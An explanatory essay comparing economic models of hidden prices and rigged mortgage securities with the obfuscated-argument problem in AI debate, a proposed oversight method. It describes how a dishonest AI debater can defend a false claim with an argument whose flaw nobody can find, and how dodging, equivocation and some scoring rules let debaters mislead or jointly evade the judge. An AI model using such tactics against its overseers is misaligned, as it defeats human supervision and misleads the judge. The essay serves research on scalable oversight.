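# Consumer obfuscation and obfuscated debate arguments: where the comparison fails and what survives it

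## What sellers hide and what debaters hide

Economists call it obfuscation when sellers make a price or a defect hard to see. A bank, for example, puts its overdraft fees several pages behind the advertisement for the account. A shop sells a mattress under a name that makes it hard to match with the same mattress elsewhere. Since the mid-2000s economists have modeled such practices formally, mostly to explain why competition does not stop them.

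The same word also appears in AI safety research. AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue over a claim and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in trials with human debaters and judges, a debater defending a false answer could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

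In both settings, complexity hides something that the buyer or judge would reject if they saw it plainly. That similarity is not enough to apply the economists' results to debate, because the settings differ in two ways. A seller usually knows what is in the fine print, while a debater with a false answer may not know which step of its own argument fails. And a buyer chooses whether to buy and at what price, while a judge decides which side wins and which loses.

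### How a debate works

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output, and those judgements become unreliable when the output is too long or difficult for a person to check. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as one remedy, in which a second AI system looks for faults and a person judges the dispute instead of the whole work.

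*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a computer program. A second system reviews the change and claims that one function returns a wrong value for a particular input. The first system traces the function on that input and defends the value. The reviewer then disputes a single step of the trace, claiming that a call to a software library behaves differently. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now has one small fact to check and can ignore the rest of the code.

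The general scheme works the same way. One debater, the proposer, argues for a claim by splitting it into subclaims that together imply it. The other, the opponent, attacks the subclaim it thinks is false. The proposer has to defend that subclaim by splitting it in turn, and the debate continues down this one branch until it reaches a statement the judge can check unaided. If an argument has 1,024 elementary steps and each round halves the number still in dispute, the judge only has to read the one step left after ten rounds.

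The hope that false claims lose rests on the fact that if a claim is false and its subclaims really do imply it, at least one subclaim is false too. The opponent picks out that subclaim, the same reasoning applies to it, and eventually the proposer is defending something the judge can see is wrong. A proposer with a true claim and a sound argument has no false subclaim to attack. In the formal game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, the judging procedure yields a number between −1 and 1; the proposer receives that number and the opponent receives its negative. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses, so an opponent who can find a flaw has good reason to point it out.

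The 2018 paper proved that a judge with limited computing power can in this way reach right answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an opponent always finds the false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with real debaters, one can trust only conclusions that a debater could verify with the computing power it actually has.

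Debate remains a research proposal. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that current practice looks more like consultancy, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy has no opponent, and in that respect it is closer to a lone seller facing a customer. In several experiments, human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

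Those experiments are encouraging but indirect. Nobody can yet test a superhuman debater with a human judge, so experimenters imitate the gap in ability by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the drawbacks of both methods and mentions earlier debates that did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Debate protocols are also still changing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a new one and describes the obfuscated arguments problem as a major obstacle to the earlier ones.

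### The obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false but can't point to the error. A small number of steps are wrong, the argument is so large that nobody is likely to find a wrong step by looking around in it, and neither debater knows where the wrong steps are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the last condition stricter by requiring that finding the flaw be computationally intractable for either debater, meaning it would take more computing steps than any real party could carry out.

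The definition depends on the difference between knowing that a claim is false and knowing which step of the argument for it is flawed. A bookkeeper whose ledger disagrees with the bank statement knows that some entry is wrong, but she may have no idea which of four thousand it is. A debater can likewise learn that a claim is false by a separate route, without finding the flaw in the argument. For example, a mathematical test can prove that a number has factors without revealing any of them.

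A dishonest debater can be as ignorant as its opponent of where its argument fails, even though it wrote the argument. In the recipe that Barnes and Christiano describe, the proposer keeps adding relevant subclaims, each of which is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that each one holds and supports the answer. After enough of these, a proposer with a wrong answer has almost certainly assumed something false, but it need not know what. Such a flaw is unplanted, meaning that it must exist because the conclusion is false, but nobody chose where to put it. By contrast, a seller who writes a penalty fee into clause 14 has planted the flaw and knows where it is.

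Obfuscated arguments are a serious problem because the judge often can't tell them from sound ones. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of catching the error is 1 percent. The honest opponent can only say that some step must be wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument for a true claim, and the judge who checks ten steps will find all ten correct, as usually happens with the flawed argument. The judge must therefore either trust long arguments and accept false claims, or distrust them and reject true ones. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish the dishonest arguments and did not find one.

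They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is either small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw if there is one, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps fail at once. Newer debate protocols use that robustness, where it is called stability.

Debaters also mislead in simpler ways that are closer to what sellers do. Barnes and Christiano saw dishonest debaters dodge questions, steer the discussion away from weak points, and make ambiguous statements whose meaning they later chose to suit themselves. A debater who does this knows its weak point, roughly as a bank knows its fees. To counter this, the researchers imposed a fixed format of claims and objections and let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that does not know which branch of the argument is under discussion. The copy must either commit to details, which exposes the flaw, or contradict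 the original. These remedies did not work against obfuscated arguments, because the debater does not know where the flaw is and so cannot reveal it under cross-examination.

### Why hiding should fail, and why it often works

In a consumer-obfuscation model, an economist makes assumptions about what sellers can conceal, what buyers notice and what each side gains, then works out the prices and amount of concealment that no seller would want to change on its own. Any such model must overcome an older argument that concealment should not be profitable at all.

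Suppose each seller offers a product whose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with every number equally common. Buyers pay $100 for each point of quality they expect. A seller can prove its product's quality at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

If every seller keeps silent, buyers expect the average, 3, and pay $300. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by proving it. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller has a 1, a 2 or a 3, so they expect 2 and pay $200. The seller with a 3 then discloses too, because proof brings $300. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a 1 or a 2 and pay $150, so the seller with a 2 discloses as well. Only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers pay $100 to anyone who stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

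The argument holds only if sellers know their own quality, proof is cheap and believable, and buyers follow the inference through to the lowest quality. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the last condition in a laboratory with 324 people and the same numbers from 1 to 5. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. About 95 percent of senders with a 4 or a 5 disclosed it. Contrary to the prediction, most senders with a 2 withheld it, and they earned more by doing so because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Over 45 rounds, play settled into full unravelling only in the version where players switched roles at random and learned the true number after each round. Buyers don't get that feedback after most purchases. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*,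 review the literature on why sellers do not disclose voluntarily.

The main families of obfuscation model each explain how hiding can survive among competing sellers.

Models of hidden add-on prices assume less of buyers. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, suppose that some buyers never think about the price of ink when they choose a printer. Sellers therefore shroud such attributes, keeping them out of buyers' view though revealing them would cost almost nothing. A rival may win no customers by pointing them out.

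In models of raised search costs, buyers are rational but find searching burdensome. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) assumes that each firm secretly chooses how long a shopper needs to learn its price, and that shoppers find each extra minute slightly more tiresome than the last. A firm that charges slightly too much can therefore keep the sale by wasting slightly more of the shopper's time, because the wearier shopper would rather buy than visit another firm. Because every firm can do this, the highest price in the market rises to the one a monopolist would charge. A monopolist would have no reason to waste shoppers' time, since it has no rivals they could visit instead.

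In models of price complexity, firms influence how many buyers become informed in the first place. In Carlin's (2009) *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, firms can make their price structures more complex, which prevents some buyers from learning the prices on offer and gives every firm more power over them. As competition increases, firms in the model tend to add complexity instead of becoming more transparent.

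In laboratory markets, Fehr and Wu (2025, *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*) found that obfuscation becomes fragile when add-ons complicate a product without adding value, because buyers tend to avoid complex products.

### Five questions for every case

No published paper appears to fully compare these models with obfuscated arguments. The nearest papers each cover one side of the comparison. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) studies AI systems as buyers facing deliberately complex prices in a simulated two-seller market. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) treats debate as a strategic channel and measures how much a debater can disclose about a hidden variable while still performing acceptably on the task.

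The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has invited economists to take up the subject. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, asks how an AI system's choice of what to reveal interacts with debate, and under what assumptions debate protocols fail. It recommends, among other tools, Paul Milgrom's 1981 work on verifiable disclosure, one of the sources of the unravelling argument. The usual account of limited rationality counts computing steps, whereas the account of the printer buyer is based on inattention. The agenda also asks whether accounts other than the usual one would predict different outcomes in debate.

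The table uses five questions to compare a textbook market case, in which a seller hides a bad price or a known defect, with an obfuscated argument in a debate.

| Question | Textbook market | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows that something is wrong? | The seller; a wary buyer may suspect it | Both debaters; the judge does not |
| Who knows where? | The seller | Nobody |
| What does finding it cost? | Time, attention or an inspection fee | More computing steps than either debater can carry out |
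| What does the receiver decide? | Whether to buy, from whom and at what price | Which debater wins |
| What does a rival gain by exposing it? | The seller's customers, if they care to move | The debate |

A seller who knows where the bad clause is can partly control how much it costs buyers to find it, and buyers can afford that cost. *Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) models a buyer who pays a small sum for each attribute she inspects and a separate sum to travel to another seller. In the model, higher travel costs raise prices while higher inspection costs lower them, so even the direction of the effect depends on which cost rises. In an obfuscated debate, finding the flaw would take the opponent more work than any real party could do, and the proposer could not reduce that work by being more candid.

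Where the flaw lies also affects what a listener can infer from silence. A buyer can treat a quiet seller as a bad one because the seller could have spoken. In a debate, an opponent's failure to name the false step supports the proposer only if the judge believes the opponent would have found a false step had there been one. Barnes and Christiano say the problem of obfuscated arguments arises when the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a real flaw would have come to light. The inference behind unravelling is therefore unreliable in an obfuscated debate, because the opponent may be silent out of honest ignorance.

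A buyer faced with a complex product can offer less, buy a simpler one or keep her money, and the distaste for complexity that Fehr and Wu observed works through choices like these. A judge who marks down a long argument helps the opponent, and in some debates the long argument is the honest one. Scoring can be graded rather than all-or-nothing, as in the game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but every point taken from one debater still goes to the other.

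The two settings differ most in the last row. An opponent in a debate wants to expose the flaw, because its whole payoff depends on doing so, but it cannot. A rival firm often could expose a hidden fee by paying for an advertisement, but it is much less clear that it would want to, because customers who learn about the fee may avoid it and stay with their current seller.

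## Hidden add-on prices: a rival who could expose them and gains nothing by it

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could profit from a competitor's overpriced supplies or repairs. It could charge less for its own, charge a little more for the machine, tell buyers that the total was lower and keep part of the saving. Gabaix and Laibson published their 2006 model partly in response, and worked out when this plan fails even if telling buyers is free.

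Evidence suggests that buyers often miss add-on charges. In a British Treasury survey, about half of respondents did not know what their own bank charged for common services. The economist Robert Hall reported that only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. On Hewlett-Packard's website, finding that cost from a printer's page took more clicks than finding any other information about the printer, although the company could have made it easier to find at almost no expense.

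### The model and an example

In the model, each firm sells a base good, such as a printer, a hotel room or a bank account, and an add-on, such as ink, phone calls or the right to let the account run low. Each firm sets both prices and at the same time decides whether to advertise the add-on price or shroud it. Advertising is free. The add-on price has a maximum, because above it customers would complain or leave, or a regulator would step in.

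Unaware buyers choose a firm by the price of the base good alone and later pay whatever the add-on costs. Aware buyers consider the add-on from the start, and if a firm hides its price, they assume it is high. They can also arrange in advance to do without the add-on, though this takes some effort. For example, a hotel guest can bring a mobile phone, or take a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If any firm advertises its add-on price, some or all of the unaware buyers become aware and watch for add-ons at every firm, including those that didn't advertise theirs.

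Suppose both goods cost nothing to supply, so a negative price means a sale below cost. Firms can charge up to $20 for the add-on, avoiding it takes a buyer $10 worth of trouble, and 75 of every 100 buyers are unaware. Competition has pushed profits down to zero.

A firm that hides its add-on price will charge the full $20. A lower price would win no customers, because unaware buyers don't look at it and aware buyers assume it is $20 anyway. Of every 100 customers, only the 75 unaware ones pay for the add-on, which brings in $1,500, or $15 per customer. Firms compete for that money by cutting the price of the base good, which everyone compares, until it sells for $15 below cost.

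An unaware buyer therefore pays −$15 for the base good and $20 for the add-on, or $5 in total. An aware buyer gets the same discount on the base good, which the unaware buyers fund, and spends $10 worth of effort avoiding the add-on, so she ends up $5 ahead.

Suppose a rival enters the market and hides nothing. It sells the base good and the add-on at cost and tells every buyer about the other sellers' charges. The table shows what each buyer pays in total, including a money value for any trouble the buyer goes to.

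| Buyer | At a firm that hides its add-on price | At the honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Still unaware | $5 | $0 |
| Aware, or newly taught | −$5 | $0 |

Exposing the add-on price wins the rival no customers. A buyer who learns about the add-on does better to stay with her current seller and avoid the add-on. Any buyers the campaign misses compare base prices, −$15 at their current seller against $0 at the rival, and stay too.

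Cutting prices doesn't make the plan profitable. To win an educated buyer, the rival has to charge her less than −$5 in total, so it loses more than $5 on every sale. If it instead matches the other firms' prices and keeps educating people, fewer of its own customers pay the $20.

Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, where debiasing means correcting a buyer's mistake. When a rival tells an unaware buyer about the add-on, her seller loses $20 of revenue and the rival gains nothing. The buyer gains only $10, because she now spends $10 on avoiding the add-on.

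### When hiding pays

The general condition follows from the same comparison. Let α be the share of unaware buyers, p̄ the maximum add-on price and e the cost of avoiding the add-on. A firm that hides the add-on price earns αp̄ per customer from add-ons, so competition drives its base price to −αp̄. An aware buyer who goes there and avoids the add-on pays −αp̄ + e in all. At an honest rival selling at cost she pays zero. She prefers the firm that hides its price when −αp̄ + e is less than zero, which means

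α > e / p̄.

In the example, e / p̄ is 10 divided by 20, or one half, and the unaware share of 75 percent is above it. The same inequality follows from a firm's own pricing choice. A firm can charge p̄ and sell the add-on only to unaware buyers, which brings in αp̄ per customer, or charge e, the most an aware buyer will pay, and sell it to everyone, which brings in e per customer.

The number of competing firms does not appear in the condition. In Gabaix and Laibson's full model, firms can also earn some profit on each customer because buyers prefer particular brands. That profit is the same whether firms hide or advertise the add-on price, so it does not change the threshold.

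Below the threshold, Shapiro's argument works. In *Shrouded Attributes*, lecture slides on the model, Sarver (2024) keeps the same prices but cuts the unaware share to 25 percent. Add-ons now bring in only $5 per customer, so the base good sells at $5 below cost, and the total cost to an aware buyer is $5, counting the effort of avoiding the add-on. A rival can match the base price of −$5, advertise an add-on at $9, and win the informed buyers at a total of $4, all of it profit. Other firms must follow, and in the end they openly price the add-on at $10 and sell the base good at $10 below cost.

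Above the threshold, hiding can last, but it need not. If all the other firms advertise their add-on prices, a firm gains little by hiding its own, because the others have already taught the buyers. In the example, hiding and advertising are both stable outcomes as long as advertising reaches more than a third of the unaware buyers. If it reaches fewer, hiding is the only stable outcome when advertising costs even a tiny amount.

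Hiding add-on prices also wastes effort. The add-on costs nothing to supply, yet the 25 of every 100 buyers who know about the price each spend $10 worth of effort to avoid it. Teaching 15 more buyers about the price would raise the waste from $250 to $400 per 100 buyers. Firms switch to open prices, which ends the waste, only when the unaware share falls to one half.

The result is weaker when buyers learn from experience. In one extension of the model, an unaware buyer pays the charge several times and then starts to avoid it. If each buyer in the example faces the charge twice and the unaware ones catch on after the first time, the condition fails because it would require more than 100 percent of buyers to be unaware. If they face it ten times and catch on after the ninth, a share of 56 percent is enough. Gabaix and Laibson expect a particular fee to become better known and cheaper over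 time, while firms invent new ones.

The evidence Gabaix and Laibson cite mostly supports their assumption about buyers. Bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account, which is better explained by learning than by a settled taste for overdrafts. In an experiment, MBA students avoided mutual funds with high fees only when the researchers put the fees in front of them. Neither finding shows why rival banks and funds keep quiet. Gabaix and Laibson also point out that buyers may not know prices simply because they are hard to find, whether or not anyone hid them. They propose computing αp̄ / e in different markets and checking whether firms hide prices more where it is high, since the model predicts hiding where the ratio is above 1.

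### When a rival does gain

The result depends on the order in which firms act. *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage* (2013) changes the model so that firms decide whether to reveal the add-on before they set prices. Hiding then almost never survives, because for nearly all parameter values at least one firm gains by exposing the add-on, which spoils its rival's attempt to hide it. This order is plausible because firms can usually change a price faster than they can undo an advertising campaign. If firms do act in this order, the persistence of hidden bank and card fees needs further explanation.

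One possible reason a rival gains nothing by exposing a hidden charge is that buyers who learn of it may give up the product altogether. Gabaix and Laibson assumed that everyone buys a base good from somebody, though they noted that a person who learned what a $50 printer costs to run might decide against owning one. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) models this possibility. Its buyers cannot avoid the hidden charge once they have bought, and its firms cannot lower the advertised price below a floor. For example, American law stops a mutual fund from paying new investors to join, because the money would come from existing ones.

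With a floor on the advertised price, competition no longer eliminates the profit from hidden charges. Suppose a product costs $20 to supply, the advertised price is at its floor of $10, and the hidden charge is $25. A deceived buyer pays $35, and her seller makes $15. An informed buyer would pay at most $25, so a firm that exposes the charge can take the whole market but makes at most $5 on each customer.

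If two firms share the market equally, each makes $15 on half of the buyers, or an average of $7.50 per buyer in the market. That is more than the $5 it could make on an informed buyer, so neither exposes the charge. With four firms, each averages only $3.75, so one of them will expose the charge, and prices then fall to cost. In general, the charge stays hidden if every firm's market share times its margin on a deceived buyer is at least the margin it could make on an informed one.

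Now suppose the product is worth only $18 to an informed buyer, less than it costs to supply. A firm that exposed the charge would have nothing it could sell at a profit, so no firm exposes it, however many firms there are. In this model, deception is therefore safest from exposure when the product is worth less than it costs to supply.

A better alternative can help keep hidden charges in place. Heidhues and colleagues consider a market that also has a better product with no hidden charge, which firms sell at cost. Buyers who know about the charge choose the better product, so they no longer put pressure on sellers of the bad one. If a firm taught the remaining buyers about the charge, they would switch too, and the firm would earn nothing by selling them the better product. A firm gains by teaching only if it can supply the better product more cheaply than anyone else and that advantage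 is worth more than its share of the profits from deception. Heidhues and colleagues apply this to actively managed funds, which charge high annual fees, and cheap funds that follow an index. They suggest it explains why index-fund specialists such as Vanguard make limited attempts to educate investors.

The opposite case is a hidden extra that is worth at least its price to buyers. Learning about it never deters anyone from buying the product, so some firm always reveals it.

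In these models, buyers who overlook a charge don't suspect anything. In *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers*, Antler and Spiegler (2024) study buyers who know that a low advertised price tends to mean high charges later. These buyers estimate the charges from the price, some better than others. Firms differ in how much they manage to extract from buyers.

Suppose, in that model, that a product costs $100 to supply and is worth $110 to every buyer, and that firms differ in skill, so the hidden charges they can extract are spread evenly from $0 to $40. If all buyers correctly infer the average hidden charge, the advertised price settles at $80. Only firms that can extract at least $20 cover their costs at that price. Their hidden charges average $30, so buyers pay $110 on average, which is what the product is worth to them. Buyers are not misled, yet half of the firms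 stay out of the market, even though each could supply the product for $10 less than it is worth to buyers.

Adding buyers who infer badly lowers the average hidden charge, because the most optimistic buyers bid up the advertised price and firms that are less good at extracting charges can then afford to enter. Trade increases at the expense of the optimistic buyers, who expected even lower charges. Buyers' errors in this model average out over time, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's unaware buyers always err in the same direction.

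Suspicion does not fully protect buyers in Jain and Whitmeyer's model either. A buyer who expects a fee late in the purchase may learn less about a product, because she knows the seller can charge her more if she finds she loves it. She also cannot react to price changes she doesn't see, so sellers have less reason to hold prices down. Buyers in the model prefer visible fees whether sellers compete or there is only one.

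### A debate in place of the market

The results so far depend largely on what a firm can earn from buyers after it tells them about the hidden prices. In Gabaix and Laibson's market it earns nothing, because those buyers get a better deal from the firm that deceived them. In Heidhues and colleagues' market it earns too little to make exposure worthwhile, or the buyers leave the market.

Debate rewards exposure differently, because the zero-sum rule gives the opponent whatever the proposer loses. Suppose the honest rival in the add-on example were rewarded the same way. Each buyer it taught would still cost the hiding firm $20 in revenue, but the rival would now receive the $20. It would expose the add-on price whatever the share of unaware buyers and however easily educated buyers could avoid the add-on. The threshold e / p̄ has no counterpart in debate, because it marks the point at which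 an honest seller can attract an educated customer, and debaters have no customers.

A market rival that also hides charges has another reason to keep quiet, because exposing the practice would reduce its own revenue too. The opponent in the kind of debate described earlier doesn't have this reason, since it has no argument of its own at stake.

The judge's position also differs from the buyer's. An educated buyer stays with the hiding firm because other buyers, who pay the hidden charges, subsidize her cheap base good. A debate has only one judge, and she gains nothing from a false step. If the opponent shows her the false step, she has no reason to go on siding with the proposer.

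Markets and debates differ most when the product or argument is worthless. In the market of Heidhues and colleagues, nobody exposes a worthless product, because nothing profitable is left to sell once buyers know the truth. In a zero-sum debate, each debater hopes the other's argument is worthless. Sellers of a worthwhile product who profit from the same deception even have a stake in each other's success, because a competitor with too small a market share might expose it. Debaters under a zero-sum rule have no such common interest.

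In Gabaix and Laibson's market, hidden add-on prices survive because a rival gains nothing by exposing them, even though it knows about the add-on, can prove its price and can tell everyone for free. This explanation does not apply to a zero-sum debate, where a debater gains by exposing a flaw in the other side's argument. Obfuscation works there because the opponent cannot find the flaw.

Markets do have parties whose business is informing buyers instead of selling to them, and Gabaix and Laibson mention consumer magazines as an example. They add that nonprofit organizations may lack money, and that for-profit ones may have reasons to give bad advice. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managing one's investments, which keeps readers coming back for more advice. In a debate, the designers set the informer's reward and can tie it directly to the proposer's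 loss.

But the zero-sum rule gives the opponent whatever the proposer loses, so the opponent has as much reason to call a sound step false as to expose a false one. The judge has to tell the two accusations apart.

### Scoring that is not zero-sum

Debate designers don't have to use the zero-sum rule. The alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed an alternative in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, in which the judge scores each turn as it happens. A debater who appears to refute the previous argument gains 1 point, and the debater who made that argument loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn. The points add up over the debate, which stops with some probability after each turn or when nobody has more to say.

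Demski wanted a debater to give up once it had run out of honest arguments. But under a zero-sum score, a losing debater has an incentive to keep arguing with false replies, since a slim chance of winning is better than none.

The size of the penalty matters because a liar may get the last word. Suppose the debate has a 10 percent chance of stopping after each turn, and the other side always refutes a lie if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, a lie earns 1 point and loses it 90 percent of the time, for an average gain of 0.1, so lying beats conceding. With a penalty of 2, the average is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and conceding is better.

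However, the same penalty can make an honest opponent concede. Suppose the proposer has made a false claim, and the opponent has a refutation that will convince the judge at first. The proposer then has a 60 percent chance of beating the refutation with a false reply. If the debate is sure to last long enough for that reply, refuting the claim is worth 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 on average and conceding is worth 0, so the opponent concedes and the false claim stands. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, refuting the claim would be worth 0.4.

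Demski's scoring can thus bring back the problem that the zero-sum rule removed. An opponent who knows exactly what is wrong may do better by saying nothing, like the honest hotel or printer company that would gain no customers by exposing its rivals' add-on prices. A commenter on the post pointed out that a dishonest first player could win this way, and Demski agreed that this was a serious fault. He later added a note conceding that he had given little argument for preferring a score that is not zero-sum.

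Demski's scheme does have one advantage over zero-sum debate, in which one debater is expected to argue for a wrong answer whenever the other has taken the right one. If researchers had a tool that could detect deliberate lying inside an AI system, penalizing every lie would stop that debater from playing its part. Under Demski's rules both debaters can be honest, so the penalty would do no harm. This advantage depends on a detection tool that is only hypothetical in his post.

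Vojtech Kovarik, whose earlier analysis Demski quotes, reached the opposite conclusion about scoring. In his example, an opponent notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the opponent's chance of winning by 5 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the explanation confuses the judge. If a confused judge means a draw, the opponent points out the flaw. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, the opponent does better to keep quiet. Such a rule might well improve discussions between people, since it rewards clarity, but in a debate meant to catch errors, it can lead a debater to leave a flaw unmentioned so that both sides avoid losing.

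A zero-sum score also works only if the debaters are trying to win. If training leaves them with aims slightly different from winning, there may be an outcome they both prefer, and neither would have a reason to stop the other from bringing it about.

Scoring also can't make up for a judge who is too easily persuaded. The commenter on Demski's post argued that if every argument, honest or dishonest, has some reply that will convince the judge, then no scoring rule makes honesty the only stable way to play, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this for debaters clever enough to find every such reply. For less capable debaters, he hoped that true refutations would be easier to find than false ones, so that training might still favor honesty. Obfuscated arguments don't meet that condition, because neither debater can find the false step.

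## Rigged mortgage securities: a seller who knows and a buyer who cannot check

Anyone can find out what printer ink costs, so the question in the last section was whether a rival would profit from telling buyers. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2009) describes a market where nobody outside the bank can find out which products are defective. The bank sells mortgage securities and puts too many bad loans into some of them. Buyers and rival banks can see which loans are in which security, but finding the rigged ones would take more computing steps than any of them could carry out.

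This model is the closest economics has to an obfuscated argument, because the buyer is limited by computation, so paying more attention doesn't help. One large difference is that the bank planted the defect and knows where it is.

### The lemons discount

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, one car in five is a worthless "lemon", and buyers cannot tell which cars are lemons. They will then pay at most $800 for a car. The $200 difference is the lemons discount, and owners of working cars bear it.

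Owners of working cars know that their cars work. If they value them at close to $1,000, they refuse $800 and leave the market. That raises the share of lemons among the cars still on sale, so buyers offer less, until only lemons are left and nobody buys. A working car sells only if its owner wants the money enough to value the car at $200 less than a buyer does, perhaps because she is moving across the country.

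In unravelling, the owner of a good product instead proves its quality. Car sellers have some ways to do this, such as repair records or a six-month warranty. The damage from the discount therefore depends on whether an honest seller can prove that the product is good.

### Why pooling should protect buyers

Mortgages have the same problem, because the bank that made a loan knows more about it than an investor does. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2011), a shorter article by the same four researchers, uses the example of a bank with 100 mortgages to explain the usual remedy. Each mortgage pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The investor knows only that the default rate is between 10 and 15 percent. The pool is worth $90 million on average at the lower rate and $85 million at the higher one, so she is uncertain of its average value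 by up to $5 million.

The bank therefore divides the pool. The investor buys the right to the first $80 million that the mortgages pay, called the senior tranche, and the bank keeps anything above that. She now loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is under 1 in 1,000 at the lower default rate and about 7 percent at the higher one. Her average loss at the higher rate is roughly $150,000. (The article gives her a 99.9 percent chance of full payment even at the higher rate, but that is the figure for the lower rate.) Not knowing the default rate now hardly matters to her. Securities of this kind are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs.

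Buyers can also learn something from how the bank divides the pool. A bank whose mortgages default at 15 percent is happy to sell the whole pool for $85 million, because that is what it is worth. A bank with better mortgages would rather keep the risky part than sell it at a price set for worse mortgages. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved that when a bank sells one such security, the lemons discount shrinks towards zero as the number of assets in the security grows.

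The assumption that loans default independently is strong, and many accounts of the 2008 crash blame its failure. Arora and colleagues suppose that it holds and that the model of the loans is correct, then ask whether buyers would be safe.

### How the bank rigs the pools

DeMarzo's proof covers a single security. A large bank sells thousands and decides which loans go into which.

In the model, loans come in classes, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every loan in a bad class defaults, while a loan in a good class pays $1 half the time and nothing otherwise. Buyers know roughly how many bad classes to expect, but only the bank knows which ones they are.

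Suppose there are 100,000 classes, of which 1,000 are bad, and the bank sells 10,000 securities. Each security contains 10,000 loans, all from different classes. It pays its holder $4,800 if at most 5,200 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. With no bad loans, about 5,000 would default, give or take 50, so the security would almost never fail.

If the bank assigns loans to securities at random, each security gets about 100 bad ones. They raise the average number of defaults to 5,050, but the chance of failure is still only about 1 in 800. Someone who owned those loans outright would lose $50 because of the bad ones, but pooling reduces the security holder's average loss to about $6.

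Suppose the bank puts 500 bad loans into one security. The average number of defaults rises to 5,250, and the security fails about 85 percent of the time. Its value drops from nearly $4,800 to about $740. Had the 500 loans been good, they would have paid only $250 in total, but as bad loans they cost the buyer more than $4,000. The bank gains what the buyer loses, because it still collects on the 4,750 or so loans that do pay and owes the buyer nothing when the security fails.

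Arora and colleagues compare this to swinging an election. In a pool of D loans, chance moves the number of defaults by about √D, so a seller who rigs a small multiple of √D loans can change the outcome. In the example, 5 percent of the loans are enough. The other securities barely change, because rigging 100 of them removes only about four bad loans from each of the remaining 9,900.

### What a buyer would have to find

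A buyer can look for rigging without knowing which classes are bad. She can draw the classes as one row of dots and the securities as another, and connect a class to a security whenever the security contains a loan from that class. Random assignment spreads the lines evenly. If a bank has rigged some securities, a group of classes and a group of securities will have far more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call such a cluster a dense subgraph, or a planted dense subgraph if someone created it deliberately.

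With unlimited computing power, a buyer could check whether any possible set of classes turns up too often in some group of securities. Random assignment almost never produces a cluster that pays the bank, so finding one would be good evidence of tampering, and she would be reassured if she found none. But no real computer could check every set, because the number of ways to choose 1,000 classes out of 100,000 has more than 2,400 digits.

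Faster methods exist that would catch a careless bank. In the example, two honest securities have about 1,000 classes in common, give or take 30. If the bank draws each rigged security's 500 bad loans at random from the 1,000 bad classes, two rigged securities have about 1,160 in common. A bank that rigged 1,000 of the securities would cost buyers about $4 million, eight times what all the bad loans would have paid, but a buyer could expose it by listing the pairs with the most overlap. To avoid detection, the bank has to plant a sparser cluster in a larger market.

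In the fullest version of the paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) go through the known methods for finding the cluster, including counting overlaps and counting small loops in the diagram, and keep the cluster below what each can detect. They then assume that a diagram with such a cluster is computationally indistinguishable from a random one, meaning that no practical method can tell them apart.

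That assumption is a conjecture. Boaz Barak, one of the four researchers, had worked with two other computer scientists on a code based on a version of it. According to *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published alongside the 2011 article, many people believe the assumption, but it could be false. It is also more specialized than the assumptions behind most results of this kind. Arora and colleagues say that better methods of finding clusters would reduce their estimates of the damage.

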